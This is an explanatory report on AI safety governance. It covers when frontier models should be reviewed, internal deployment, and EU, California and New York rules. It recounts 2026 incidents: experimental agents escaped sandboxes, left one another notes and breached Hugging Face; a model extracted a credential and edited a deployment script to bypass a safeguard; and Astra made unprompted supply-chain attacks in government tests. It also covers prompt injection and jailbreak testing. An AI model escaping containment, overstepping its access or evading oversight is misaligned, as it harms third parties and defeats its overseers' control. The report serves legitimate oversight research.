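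Outside evaluators who work through an API also can't verify which weights produced the answers. The Code, by Samwald and colleagues, entitles external evaluators to adequate access, including, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It defines "model" as all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used. The release version should normally be one of these. But the appendix on evaluations sets no date by which the weights must stop changing, so an evaluator can spend 20 business days on a checkpoint that Tarn replaces the following week. The assessors who began work inside OpenAI in November 2026 are better placed because they can inspect records of changes to the training.

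### Three ways to close the gap

*Freezing the weights* is the most straightforward option. Tarn stops training on day 90, gives the evaluators exactly the weights it intends to ship, and releases on day 118 if the results are good. Its chips can work on another run in the meantime. The drawback is the four-week delay, which any repair lengthens because the changed weights must be evaluated again. Suppose each full evaluation has an even chance of finding a problem that takes a week to fix. On average, Tarn will then need two rounds of evaluation and wait nine weeks. This gives a company a motive to leave small problems alone, or to patch them with a filter outside the model so that the evaluation of the weights still applies.

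Evaluators can avoid most of the delay by doing the slow work on a late checkpoint, then running the same automated tests on both that checkpoint and the final weights and looking for differences. Google DeepMind does something similar when it checks for material capability changes. These checks draw on a model's size, provenance and benchmark scores, and may include light versions of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

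A quick comparison can miss rare behaviour. Suppose the earlier checkpoint takes some forbidden action in 1% of scenarios and the final weights do so in 2%. With 1,000 scenarios each, the expected difference is about 1.8 standard errors, just under the conventional threshold for statistical significance, so Tarn would miss the doubling about half the time. With 5,000 scenarios each, the difference is about four standard errors and hard to miss. Some evaluations also have no quick version. For example, a study of whether novices do better in a laboratory with the model's help can't be rerun overnight.

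*Claiming results only for the checkpoint tested* takes no extra work and should be standard. A published result should identify the checkpoint, the variant and the day of the run, so that readers know how much training came afterwards. But accurate labelling does not help anyone decide about a different set of weights. If Tarn announces that outside experts found no serious problems in the day-45 checkpoint, the statement may be true and still mislead customers who install the day-90 agent.

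Capability results and tendency results go out of date differently, so Tarn could test them on different schedules. It could run its automated suite every week and start the slow capability studies on day 62, using a helpful-only variant, so that the results arrive as training ends on day 90. The agent would by then have had 45% more RL training than on day 62, compared with 100% more under the doubling rule. Tarn would then freeze the weights for a week while evaluators tested the tendencies of the version customers will get, preferably with some of the outsiders' own scenarios, and compared a helpful-only variant of the final weights with the day-62 variant. If little had changed, Tarn could release on day 97 instead of day 118. If the comparison showed a jump in a dangerous skill, Tarn would have to keep the weights frozen for the other three weeks.

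## What does a review tied to public release leave out?

All of these schedules count back from the day Tarn's customers get the agent. By then, the company's engineers will have used it on their own code for two months. A review that finishes just before release comes too late to inform the decision to start that internal use. If Tarn kept the agent for itself, nothing would trigger the review.

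### Why release became the usual moment

Release is easy to build a rule around because it happens on a known date, concerns a named version, and is visible outside the company. Once a model is on sale, users report problems, and researchers, journalists and competitors study it. Kwon and Casper point out that a system that only staff use produces none of these signals, so a regulator may not know it exists.

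Release can also be hard to undo. If Tarn published the agent's weights, strangers would copy them, and Tarn could not recall the copies if it later found a problem. If Tarn offered the agent through an API instead, it could withdraw access more easily, but it could not reverse what customers had already done. This is a good reason to review thoroughly before release, whatever else a developer reviews.

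Most legal duties attach to the moment a developer makes a model available to others. The EU's obligations for general-purpose models apply to providers that place a model on the market. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and require a developer to publish a transparency report before it does so. Kwon and Casper trace this pattern to product regulation, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger lies in how customers use it. That assumption suits products like kettles, but an agent with access to its developer's servers can do damage before it has any customers.

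### What happens before a release, or without one

OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) collects these figures and suggests that the period of internal use before release has become shorter. The evidence is thin, because the three weeks it gives for GPT-5 is only how long METR had access, and OpenAI's own staff may have had the model for longer. METR estimated in May 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones (cited in Pistillo, 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

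Internal use may not have a clear first day either. Late in the training of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots for provisional use, and more and more people began using them. A rule that required a review before internal deployment would have to specify which snapshot, or how many users, counted as deployment.

Staff also tend to use a model under different conditions from customers. Some work with helpful-only variants, because refusals get in the way of research. Kwon and Casper describe internal systems that can read a company's private code, write experimental code and start training runs, and employees who can rewrite the instructions that govern a system's behaviour. If Tarn's agent goes wrong, a customer's copy may damage that customer's files, but the copy inside Tarn could alter the code that trains the next model.

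Some models never reach the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small group of cybersecurity partners and did not plan to sell it generally, because wide access would have made attacks on major operating systems and browsers easier. Both Delaney and colleagues and *AI Behind Closed Doors* argue that companies may also hold back models that speed up AI research, because selling them would help competitors catch up. If duties begin only at release, they never apply to a model that a developer keeps for itself, even if it is the developer's most capable one.

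### The Hugging Face incident

The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case so far, because most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), this was an experimental model from RL runs that began in May and June, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's commercial models. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things, and only a few staff used it, for research. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests from customers.

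OpenAI's first statement described the main model as "pre-release", as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The August account called it an internal prototype that was not intended for release. The prototype therefore had no release review ahead of it, as a pre-release model would have.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI's technical report traces the problem back to training runs two months earlier:

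- *8 May.* An agent in a training run received a task that it could not finish without the internet. It tried to get out and failed, but left a file in a software service that many runs shared.
- *12 to 26 May.* Other agents began leaving each other notes in the same service, and some reached the internet. An internal team saw examples of both.
- *27 June.* A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were exchanging notes and probing the network. The staff on call advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.
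- *4 to 7 July.* The agents' activity put the shared service out of action. OpenAI repaired it, closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its cyber evaluations.
- *8 to 13 July.* Agents got back onto the internet, looked for solutions to their tasks and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- *19 and 20 July.* Another alert led OpenAI to the agents. It connected them to Hugging Face four days after that company had made the intrusion public.

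The headline of Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is fair. OpenAI concedes that it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals, and that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board.

OpenAI had tested the prototype's sandbox and used security tools to monitor the network. But the monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct did not cover these evaluations. OpenAI had switched off the production safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. Its August account mentions no formal review of the prototype before it entered the tests.

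### Which unit would have covered it?

A release review of GPT-5.6 Sol would have covered the product that customers use, which behaves differently. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Running the model with ChatGPT's production harness and system prompt could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. If the rate were 1% without them and 0.01% with them, a reviewer who ran the production version 1,000 times would have less than a 10% chance of seeing even one attack.

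| Unit of review | Would it have covered the activity in July? |
|---|---|
| Release | Not the prototype; GPT-5.6 Sol only in the configuration that customers get |
| Checkpoint | Only in part: the evaluation was itself a test of checkpoints, and the harm happened during the test |
| Training run | It would have covered the events of May, but not the evaluations in July |
| Internal deployment | Only if the term includes tests as well as staff use |
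| Evaluation, with its sandbox and network | Yes, but one evaluation at a time |
| Developer | Yes, if the review went into enough detail to include the shared service |

A review at the end of the RL training would have had a good chance of finding the problem in time. When OpenAI later searched the records of a run that contributed to the prototype, it found that probing the infrastructure and sending unauthorised messages to other agents had both become more common as training went on. OpenAI had used hindsight to improve its monitors before that search, so reviewers in June might have seen less. But one of its teams had already noticed the messages in May, without the improved monitors.

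Reviewers could also have examined the evaluation itself. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 were 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Reviewers of the plan could have asked what a very persistent agent would do with a task that might have no solution, and whether the agent had any acceptable way to give up.

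Neither review would have shown how the problem spread from one model to another. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model, from the same family as the then-unreleased Astra, found keys that the earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain control of the shared service. A reviewer could have studied the second model thoroughly and still missed this, because the keys were in the infrastructure. The unit of review that best fits this case is therefore the environment where models execute code, including every training run, evaluation and staff tool that shares it. That unit can be called "internal deployment", but only if the definition includes tests.

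### Anthropic's breaches and a paused deployment

Anthropic disclosed a similar problem on 30 July. Anadolu Agency reported that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Opus 4.7 was a public model, so a release review offered no protection here either. The fault lay in how Anthropic had set up the tests. The comparison with OpenAI also shows that an ordinary configuration mistake can lead to a breach, even without an extraordinary escape.

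In a third case, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one meant to keep working on a single task for a long time. The company was deciding whether to keep using the model internally, and a regime that reviews only releases would not cover that decision.

### Two readings of the EU AI Act

Whether the AI Act covers internal use depends on its wording, which differs for systems and models. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider places on the market or "puts into service", and putting into service includes supplying a system for the provider's own use. For general-purpose models, the Act refers only to placing on the market.

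On the narrow reading, a model that stays inside the company is therefore outside the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97 also lifts the obligations for a provider's own model when it is used in purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

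On the broad reading, the Act covers the model because of the system around it. Under Recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with the weights alone, so Tarn gives its agent tools, permissions and access to code, and in doing so puts a system into service for its own use. Pistillo finds this argument more persuasive than stretching "placing on the market" to include a company's own business use. The Act could then apply if Tarn's staff in the Union used the agent, or perhaps if they only used research it had produced elsewhere.

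The broad reading still allows exceptions. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a provider develops and uses solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes into service or a model reaches the market. To interpret "scientific", Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law, which treats controlled experiments with less than a tonne of a substance per year as scientific research and scaling up production as product research. By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to deceive so that they can study deception would be exempt, but an agent that speeds up work on the next commercial model would not be.

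The reading makes little difference for Tarn's agent, because Tarn intends to sell it and the duty to assess a covered model already extends to the months before release. For a model that never goes on sale, whether the Act applies at all may depend on the reading. OpenAI's prototype is a hard case even on the broad reading. Training for persistence looks like product research, so Article 2(6) probably would not exempt it. But the July activity happened in tests, and a company in OpenAI's position could invoke Article 2(8) for a model it had not yet put into service. A regulator could answer that some staff were already using the model.

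The broad reading seems better, because under the narrow one the Act would cover a modest internal system built on a specialised model but not a far more capable one built on a general-purpose model. No court has settled which reading is correct. Kwon and Casper add that providers must submit detailed Model Reports only when they place a model on the market. For a purely internal model, the AI Office would mainly see a general description of the company's procedures and reports of serious incidents.

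### Duties in California and New York

California and New York both address internal use explicitly, in nearly identical terms. A large frontier developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a frontier model or "use it extensively internally". It must send the authorities a confidential summary of its internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Reports of critical incidents are due within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours where people are in imminent danger, and must state whether internal use was involved. New York's act takes effect in January 2027.

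Neither law defines "extensively", and whether OpenAI's prototype was used extensively depends on the definition. Few employees used it, but its use may have been extensive if measured by the number of agents running at once or the computing power they consumed. Those measures fit the risk better than a count of employees, because the agents did the damage with hardly any staff involved.

The whole Hugging Face episode could have fallen between two quarterly summaries, because only 66 days passed between the first failed attempt to reach the internet and the last day of the intrusion. Tarn's two months of internal use could have too. The regulator also receives each summary without the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either law that provides an independent way to check it. Delaney and colleagues note that the states require developers to describe their practices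 and follow them, but set no minimum standard for what those practices must achieve.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, of May 2026, applies its risk process to models that people outside the company can use. It extends the process to internal deployment only "in some cases", and then only for "risks resulting from circumventing oversight mechanisms". The Californian text is wider, because it requires an approach to catastrophic risk from internal use and gives circumvention of oversight as just one example. OpenAI's stated scope does not clearly include other risks from internal use, such as an employee using an unreleased model to design a weapon.

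The agents' conduct in July falls under circumventing oversight, so the framework could have applied to it. That would depend on whether the tests counted as internal deployment and on which cases OpenAI meant, since it does not list them. The company's separate *Preparedness Framework* may go further than the law requires, so someone may have reviewed the model even if the first framework was too narrow to cover it.

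### A common standard for internal-use reports

In April 2026, Delaney and colleagues proposed a single report format that would satisfy California, New York and the EU. They define "internal use" as the use of unreleased models and of released models with extra abilities, wider access or fewer safety filters. This definition would cover GPT-5.6 Sol without its classifiers.

A developer would decide whether a report is due by answering three questions:

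1. Does the internal system pose a higher risk than anything the developer has released? It may be more capable or have fewer safeguards, or the developer may have trained it in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. Adding one tool or editing a system prompt is not normally enough.
2. Has the earlier safety case stopped holding? If so, the developer has 14 days to send the regulator an update, which has to be comprehensive if the case has largely failed. A serious unforeseen incident also calls for a new case.
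3. Have three months passed since the last report? A quarterly report is then due even if nothing much has changed, in case many small changes have added up to a large one.

The safety case would consider whether a model has the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It would do the same for employees who might misuse the model, but in a confidential annex so that the report does not become a guide for them. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments based on a lack of means to weaken first, as models become more capable. Arguments based on a lack of opportunity depend on access controls and monitoring, and are strongest when people regularly test those controls by attacking them.

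Under this standard, OpenAI's late-May discovery that agents were exchanging notes and reaching the internet would have undermined any safety case based on a lack of opportunity. A report would have been due by about 9 June, a month before the intrusion into Hugging Face, which is a clear improvement on a quarterly summary. But somebody would have had to recognise that the discovery affected the safety case, and the news did not reach the people who ran the response in July. The standard also requires a report but not permission to continue, so a developer could send an accurate update on day 14 and leave the agents running.

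### Is internal use contained?

Developers can reasonably argue for treating internal use more lightly than public release. They know their employees, control the machines and can shut a model down without notifying customers. OpenAI's governance framework describes models as running in sandboxes with limited network access by default. Reviewing every internal variant as if it were a product would also slow research, including safety research. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly written rule could burden legitimate work.

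The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against the claim that models are contained. Agents repeatedly got past a sandbox that OpenAI had tested, and Anthropic evaluations that should have been harmless reached real organisations. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or its products, but Hugging Face's production systems were affected, and Hugging Face had no say in the risk.

A developer can shut down an internal model more easily than it can recall published weights, but it can do so quickly only if it knows where every copy is running. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family of models and locked the weights, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more checkpoint.

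The objection about speed is stronger, but it depends on what the review involves. Before staff began using Mythos Preview, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review that included checks for deliberate underperformance on tests. That is short compared with the six weeks of internal use that followed. It is also short compared with the two weeks for which OpenAI halted some of its RL training after the Hugging Face incident. A company also doesn't need to report on each variant separately. Delaney and colleagues would let it assess the riskiest of several similar models and explain why the argument extends to the others.

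However, a one-day review might well have missed the problem with OpenAI's prototype. OpenAI found that the agents behind the incident had used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning, and that some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. A short test would have ended before that stage. Persistent agents therefore need both a brief check before internal use and monitoring for as long as they work, which delays researchers less than a long review in advance.

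Someone must also have the authority to act on what monitoring finds. On 27 June, staff looked at the right evaluation, saw that its agents were exchanging notes and let it continue. A review with better boundaries would not have changed that decision by itself. OpenAI has since begun to write clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who must approve its restart.

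## Why can one model need different verdicts in different deployments?

The same weights can behave very differently when the harness and system prompt change, as OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol after the Hugging Face incident showed. An evaluation result therefore describes weights in a particular configuration, so a verdict on one deployment may not hold for another.

OpenAI's danger threshold takes tools and access into account. Astra reached the "Critical" level because, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Tarn's agent could likewise be safe enough in a sealed environment but too dangerous on a hospital's servers.

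### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the benchmark's makers published two scores for Astra on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. It scored 99.9% in a second harness, which kept its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness, far above its best result in the first.

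OpenAI had found a similar effect that July with GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the same two features raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but it uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, so the lower score was a poor guide to what the model could do for its users.

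ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. A common harness allows a fair comparison between developers, while the developer's own features show how well a model performs in a setup designed for it. Safety reviewers usually need the second result, since an attacker has no reason to choose a neutral harness. Comparing scores from different harnesses causes errors. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news outlets, including The Next Web itself, set Astra's 99.9% beside a 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the other harness. The opposite mistake would be worse in a safety review, because if Tarn tested its new agent in a weaker harness than it used for the old one, the comparison could hide a real increase in danger.

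### Tools, time and repeated attempts

A long cyberattack requires a model to remember what it has tried, as a harmless puzzle game does. OpenAI had Astra try to attack a widely used browser, with web access, the highest effort setting and up to 64 subagents (further instances that work on parts of a task). Experts supervised the test but gave the model no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack, but the experts then found that this build of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours.

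A test limited to one day would have recorded a failure, and one limited to 30 hours would have recorded a success against the weaker build only. This single case is not enough to estimate how quickly success grows with time, but it shows how much a finding that something cannot be done may depend on when the evaluators stop.

Irregular, an outside security company, tested Astra under other conditions, including no public internet access. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, its report, describes a set of tasks against current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges but made no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's targets also differed from OpenAI's, so the internet access and subagents may not explain the difference in results. Still, a reviewer who had only Irregular's result might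 have placed Astra below the Critical level.

The number of attempts matters too. On ten multi-stage attack scenarios, Astra's average success rate in Irregular's tests was 59%, but it solved nine of the ten at least once. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a single attempt has a 5% chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and fifty give 92%. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true figures will usually be lower. But an attacker who can tell when an attack has worked needs only one success. To account for repeated attempts, OpenAI plots the success rate on ExploitGym, the benchmark involved in the Hugging Face incident, against the number of tokens the model produces. This is better than a single score because a reviewer can find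 the result for the token budget a given deployment allows.

Tools also expose the model to attack. An agent that reads web pages or email may find instructions that an attacker planted to redirect it, which is called prompt injection. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. If that rate held in use and the attacks were independent, an agent that met 100 of them would have a 19% chance of following at least one. A copy that reads only its own user's files would meet far fewer, and one that can't send data anywhere could do less harm if an attack succeeded.

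### One model for two groups of users

In June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has the safeguards lifted in some areas, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 does not respond to prompts about security, biology or chemistry, and gives deliberately weaker answers about building advanced AI. Anthropic tuned these safeguards to be cautious and found that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions.

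In September, Anthropic again released one model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* quotes the company as calling them "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards". Fable 5.1 is generally available, while Mythos 5.1 is open only to vetted users.

OpenAI divided access to Astra in a similar way. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI can also make Astra's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as high-risk, so two people with the same product may get different behaviour.

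It may seem odd to give the most dangerous version the fewest safeguards. A rough formula for the expected number of successful attacks per day shows why it can be reasonable:

attacks = n × m × s × (1 − b)

Here n is the number of tasks per day, m the share that users intend as attacks, s the chance that the model succeeds at an attack in this configuration, and b the share of attacks that the safeguards block. Suppose the public sends Tarn's agent a million tasks a day, and one in 10,000 is malicious. If the agent would succeed at 20% of the malicious tasks and the safeguards block 99%, then 0.2 attacks succeed per day, or one every five days. Suppose instead that vetted security firms send 10,000 tasks a day, one in a million is malicious, and the agent succeeds at 40% of those with nothing blocked. Then 0.004 attacks succeed per day, or one every 250 days.

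The unguarded deployment is fifty times safer in this example, but only while the vetting works. If a thief took over one vetted account and ran 1,000 malicious tasks a day, the expected number would rise to 400. No test of the model measures how well Tarn checks its customers or protects their accounts, so a review of restricted access has to examine both separately.

### The number of copies

The formula also shows why scale matters. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI ran a simulation with 54,218 of its internal coding tasks and recorded 34 flags for more serious misaligned behaviour by Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case Astra extracted a service credential and used it to read Slack messages, and in another it changed a deployment script to bypass a safeguard.

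That is about one flag per 1,600 tasks. A firm that gives the agent 100 tasks a day would see a flag roughly every 16 days and could investigate each one properly. A deployment with a million tasks a day would produce about 630 flags a day. The rate may differ for other kinds of work, and a flag does not always mean damage. But Tarn could reasonably approve a trial with 100 tasks a day and refuse a general launch until it had enough monitoring, even though the agent is the same in both. Many copies can also affect one another, as OpenAI's agents did when they exchanged notes in a shared service.

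### The unrestricted version and the version users meet

Evaluators have to choose how many of a model's safeguards to leave in place during testing. Testing the least restricted version gives an idea of what the model could do if it were stolen or its safeguards failed, while testing the version available to users shows how exposed people are now.

According to OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disabled GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber classifiers for testing and, in one exercise, gave the model live internet access to bring conditions closer to those of a human attacker. AISI later tested a pre-release version of Astra, also without the cyber classifiers. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that, in a full simulation, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs without being asked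 to, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 29.2% doesn't estimate how often a customer's copy of Astra will do this, because AISI chose the scenario and the public product has further safeguards, including a monitor that looks for misaligned actions and can intervene. But the result is a good reason to test that monitor thoroughly, since the model may take such actions if nothing stops it.

Tests of the guarded version can understate a model's capabilities. One of OpenAI's biology tests has 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory problems, with an expert baseline of 80%. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63%, and declined to answer many others fully. Counting all those incomplete responses as correct raises the score to 90%, which implies there were 16. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, excludes refused questions from its own scores, which here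 would give 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra therefore scores below the expert baseline with its refusals in place, but might exceed it for someone who got past them.

Testing only a helpful-only variant may not show the most a model can do, because that variant sometimes scores lower than the ordinary one. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the helpful-only version of OpenAI's Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. On a test of predicting which animal cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only version scored higher, at 0.45 against 0.42. An evaluator who wants an upper bound should therefore test several variants and use the highest score.

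Tarn does not need to worry much about its filters if the unrestricted agent can do little harm, but if that agent is dangerous, the verdict depends entirely on the safeguards, and evaluators should attack them persistently. In one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI counts the defence as successful only if it holds in all n attempts. If a defence fails on average once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of breaking it.

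### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice applies to models, not systems, but signatories also have to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it, as far as they can foresee them. Samwald and colleagues list access to tools, scalability, the release strategy, the level of human oversight and the number of users among the sources of risk.

Appendix 3.2 sets two minimum conditions for elicitation in a full evaluation. Evaluators must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must match its expected use context, for instance with equivalent scaffolding and tools. That context includes products the developer plans or is considering, and known uses of similar models unless the developer can rule out the same use of its own. If Tarn's competitors sell agents with access to customers' servers, Tarn can't justify testing its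 agent only in a sealed environment by saying it expects no other use.

Appendix 3.4, by contrast, sets a rule on access to the least guarded version of the model, such as a helpful-only one. Appendix 3.3 requires evaluators to test safeguards against jailbreaks and hostile fine-tuning. The more the decision depends on those safeguards, the more thorough the tests must be.

Developers were already doing some of this when the Code was new. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares developers' methods with Appendix 3.2, records flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per question in some tests on biological and similar weapons.

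However, the Code requires signatories to decide whether the combined risks from the model's versions are acceptable, not to give a separate verdict on each deployment. A single verdict can still cover different deployments if it has conditions. For example, Tarn could find its agent's risks acceptable provided that only vetted firms get the version without cyber filters and that customers' copies stay within a stated token budget.

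### Weights that anyone can download

No such conditions hold once a developer publishes the weights. Fable 5 depends on classifiers that run alongside the model. If Anthropic published its weights, people who downloaded them could leave out the classifiers and have roughly what Mythos users have, without being vetted. They would also choose the tools, the harness, the inference budget and the number of copies. Refusals trained into the weights would remain at first, but further fine-tuning can remove them.

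Hardware partly limits who can run a model. At two bytes per parameter, Tarn's assistant takes up 800 gigabytes and needs at least ten chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The small student model takes up 40 gigabytes and fits on one. These limits slow down a lone amateur more than a criminal group, and they weaken as hardware gets cheaper.

Developers should therefore treat open weights as a deployment in which they control nothing. Before publishing, Tarn should test a variant after hostile fine-tuning, in the best harness it can find and with as much computing power as a serious attacker could afford. It also needs a safety margin for improvements it can't foresee. Stelling and colleagues point out that better scaffolding or new attack methods can require stronger safeguards even if the model's capabilities stay constant. Tarn could respond by tightening the filters on a model it hosts,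 but it can't do that for copies that other people hold.

Supporters of open weights can reply that a review should count only the added danger. If a closed model or an ordinary textbook already gives an attacker the same help, publishing Tarn's weights adds little danger. This is a fair point, and the benefits of open models for researchers count too. But Ziosi and colleagues warn that comparing each release with a moving baseline can hide a steady rise in total risk. If ten successive releases each add 5% to the risk of the one before, each increase looks small, but together they raise the total by 63%.

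### Too many deployments to review

The obvious objection is that nobody can review every configuration. Suppose Tarn's agent has five optional tools (32 possible subsets), four effort levels, three safeguard settings and three types of customer. That makes 32 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 1,152 combinations. A single team spending 20 business days on each would need about 92 years.

Tarn could group the combinations into classes and review each class by its upper bound. If the agent can't carry out a certain attack with every tool, the largest budget and no filters, it is unlikely to manage it with less. Five classes might be enough:

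| Class | Limits that Tarn enforces | What evaluators test |
|---|---|---|
| Public chat | No code execution; a token limit; all filters on | The highest permitted settings, with and without filters |
| Sealed agent | Code execution without a network; a limit on copies | The best available harness; attempts to leave the sandbox |
| Connected agent | Monitoring of all actions; a limit on copies | Long tasks with server access; planted instructions |
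| Vetted security firms | Named users; protected accounts | A helpful-only variant with specialists' tools; the vetting |
| Open weights | None | Variants after hostile fine-tuning, with a margin for better harnesses |

More resources sometimes make a model less capable, so the argument from upper bounds doesn't always hold. In the Standard harness on ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to "none" and 17.5% at low effort. Evaluators should therefore try several configurations near the top of a class instead of assuming that the most generous one is the most dangerous.

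Testing only the best-equipped agent in a class works less well for tendencies. The OpenAI agent that tried to reach the internet in early May had a reason to break out because it lacked a tool and could not finish its task offline. A test of the best-equipped agent could miss this, so evaluators also need to sample ordinary configurations and awkward ones, such as a task that is impossible because a tool is missing.

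Classes can also be unfair. If the restrictions on connected agents are set for the riskiest case, a copy on a hospital network, they also apply to a bookshop that wants help with its stock list. Tarn could review a narrower class for small businesses if enough customers would benefit. But every extra class gives a company another chance to describe a risky product as low-risk, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that general-purpose systems fit badly into any single category. Tarn should therefore choose limits that its own servers enforce. The limits also have to apply to the class as a whole, because a customer with ten accounts could otherwise run ten times as many copies as the review assumed.

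## When can an earlier review stand for a changed model?

A verdict on a class of deployments also assumes that the model has not changed since evaluators tested it. Some months after release, Tarn fine-tunes its assistant again. Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, the fine-tuned version still counts as the same model, but Tarn has to decide whether the old review covers it. Repeating the whole review would take a month, but if Tarn repeats none of it, its only evidence will be about weights that its customers no longer use.

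### When the EU Code requires an update

Under the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Tarn sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why it considers the model's risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. Measure 7.6 requires an update when Tarn has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the explanation. The Code gives five examples:

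- One of the conditions that Tarn listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances (such as its tools and computing power) have changed materially or will do so.
- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in a materially different way.
- A serious incident or near miss has occurred with this model or a similar one.
- New developments cast doubt on the earlier assessment, for instance a much better method of evaluation.

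If a rival's agent with similar abilities breaks out of a sandbox, Tarn may have to reopen its own report without having changed anything.

When the cause lies outside the company, Tarn has a "reasonable amount of time" to respond. But if a deliberate change triggers an update, Tarn must finish the new report and a full risk assessment before it puts the changed model on the market. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, summarises this as a duty to repeat the process before a "significant update". The Code does not define "materially", so a developer that honestly considers a change minor can ship it the same day.

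As a backstop, signatories must send an updated report at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report, if they will market a more capable model in less than a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for every risk they have identified.

### "Substantially modified" in American state law

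California's *SB 53* (2025) requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments. The act's list of definitions doesn't include "substantially modified". Instead, a large developer must describe in its published framework how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a report.

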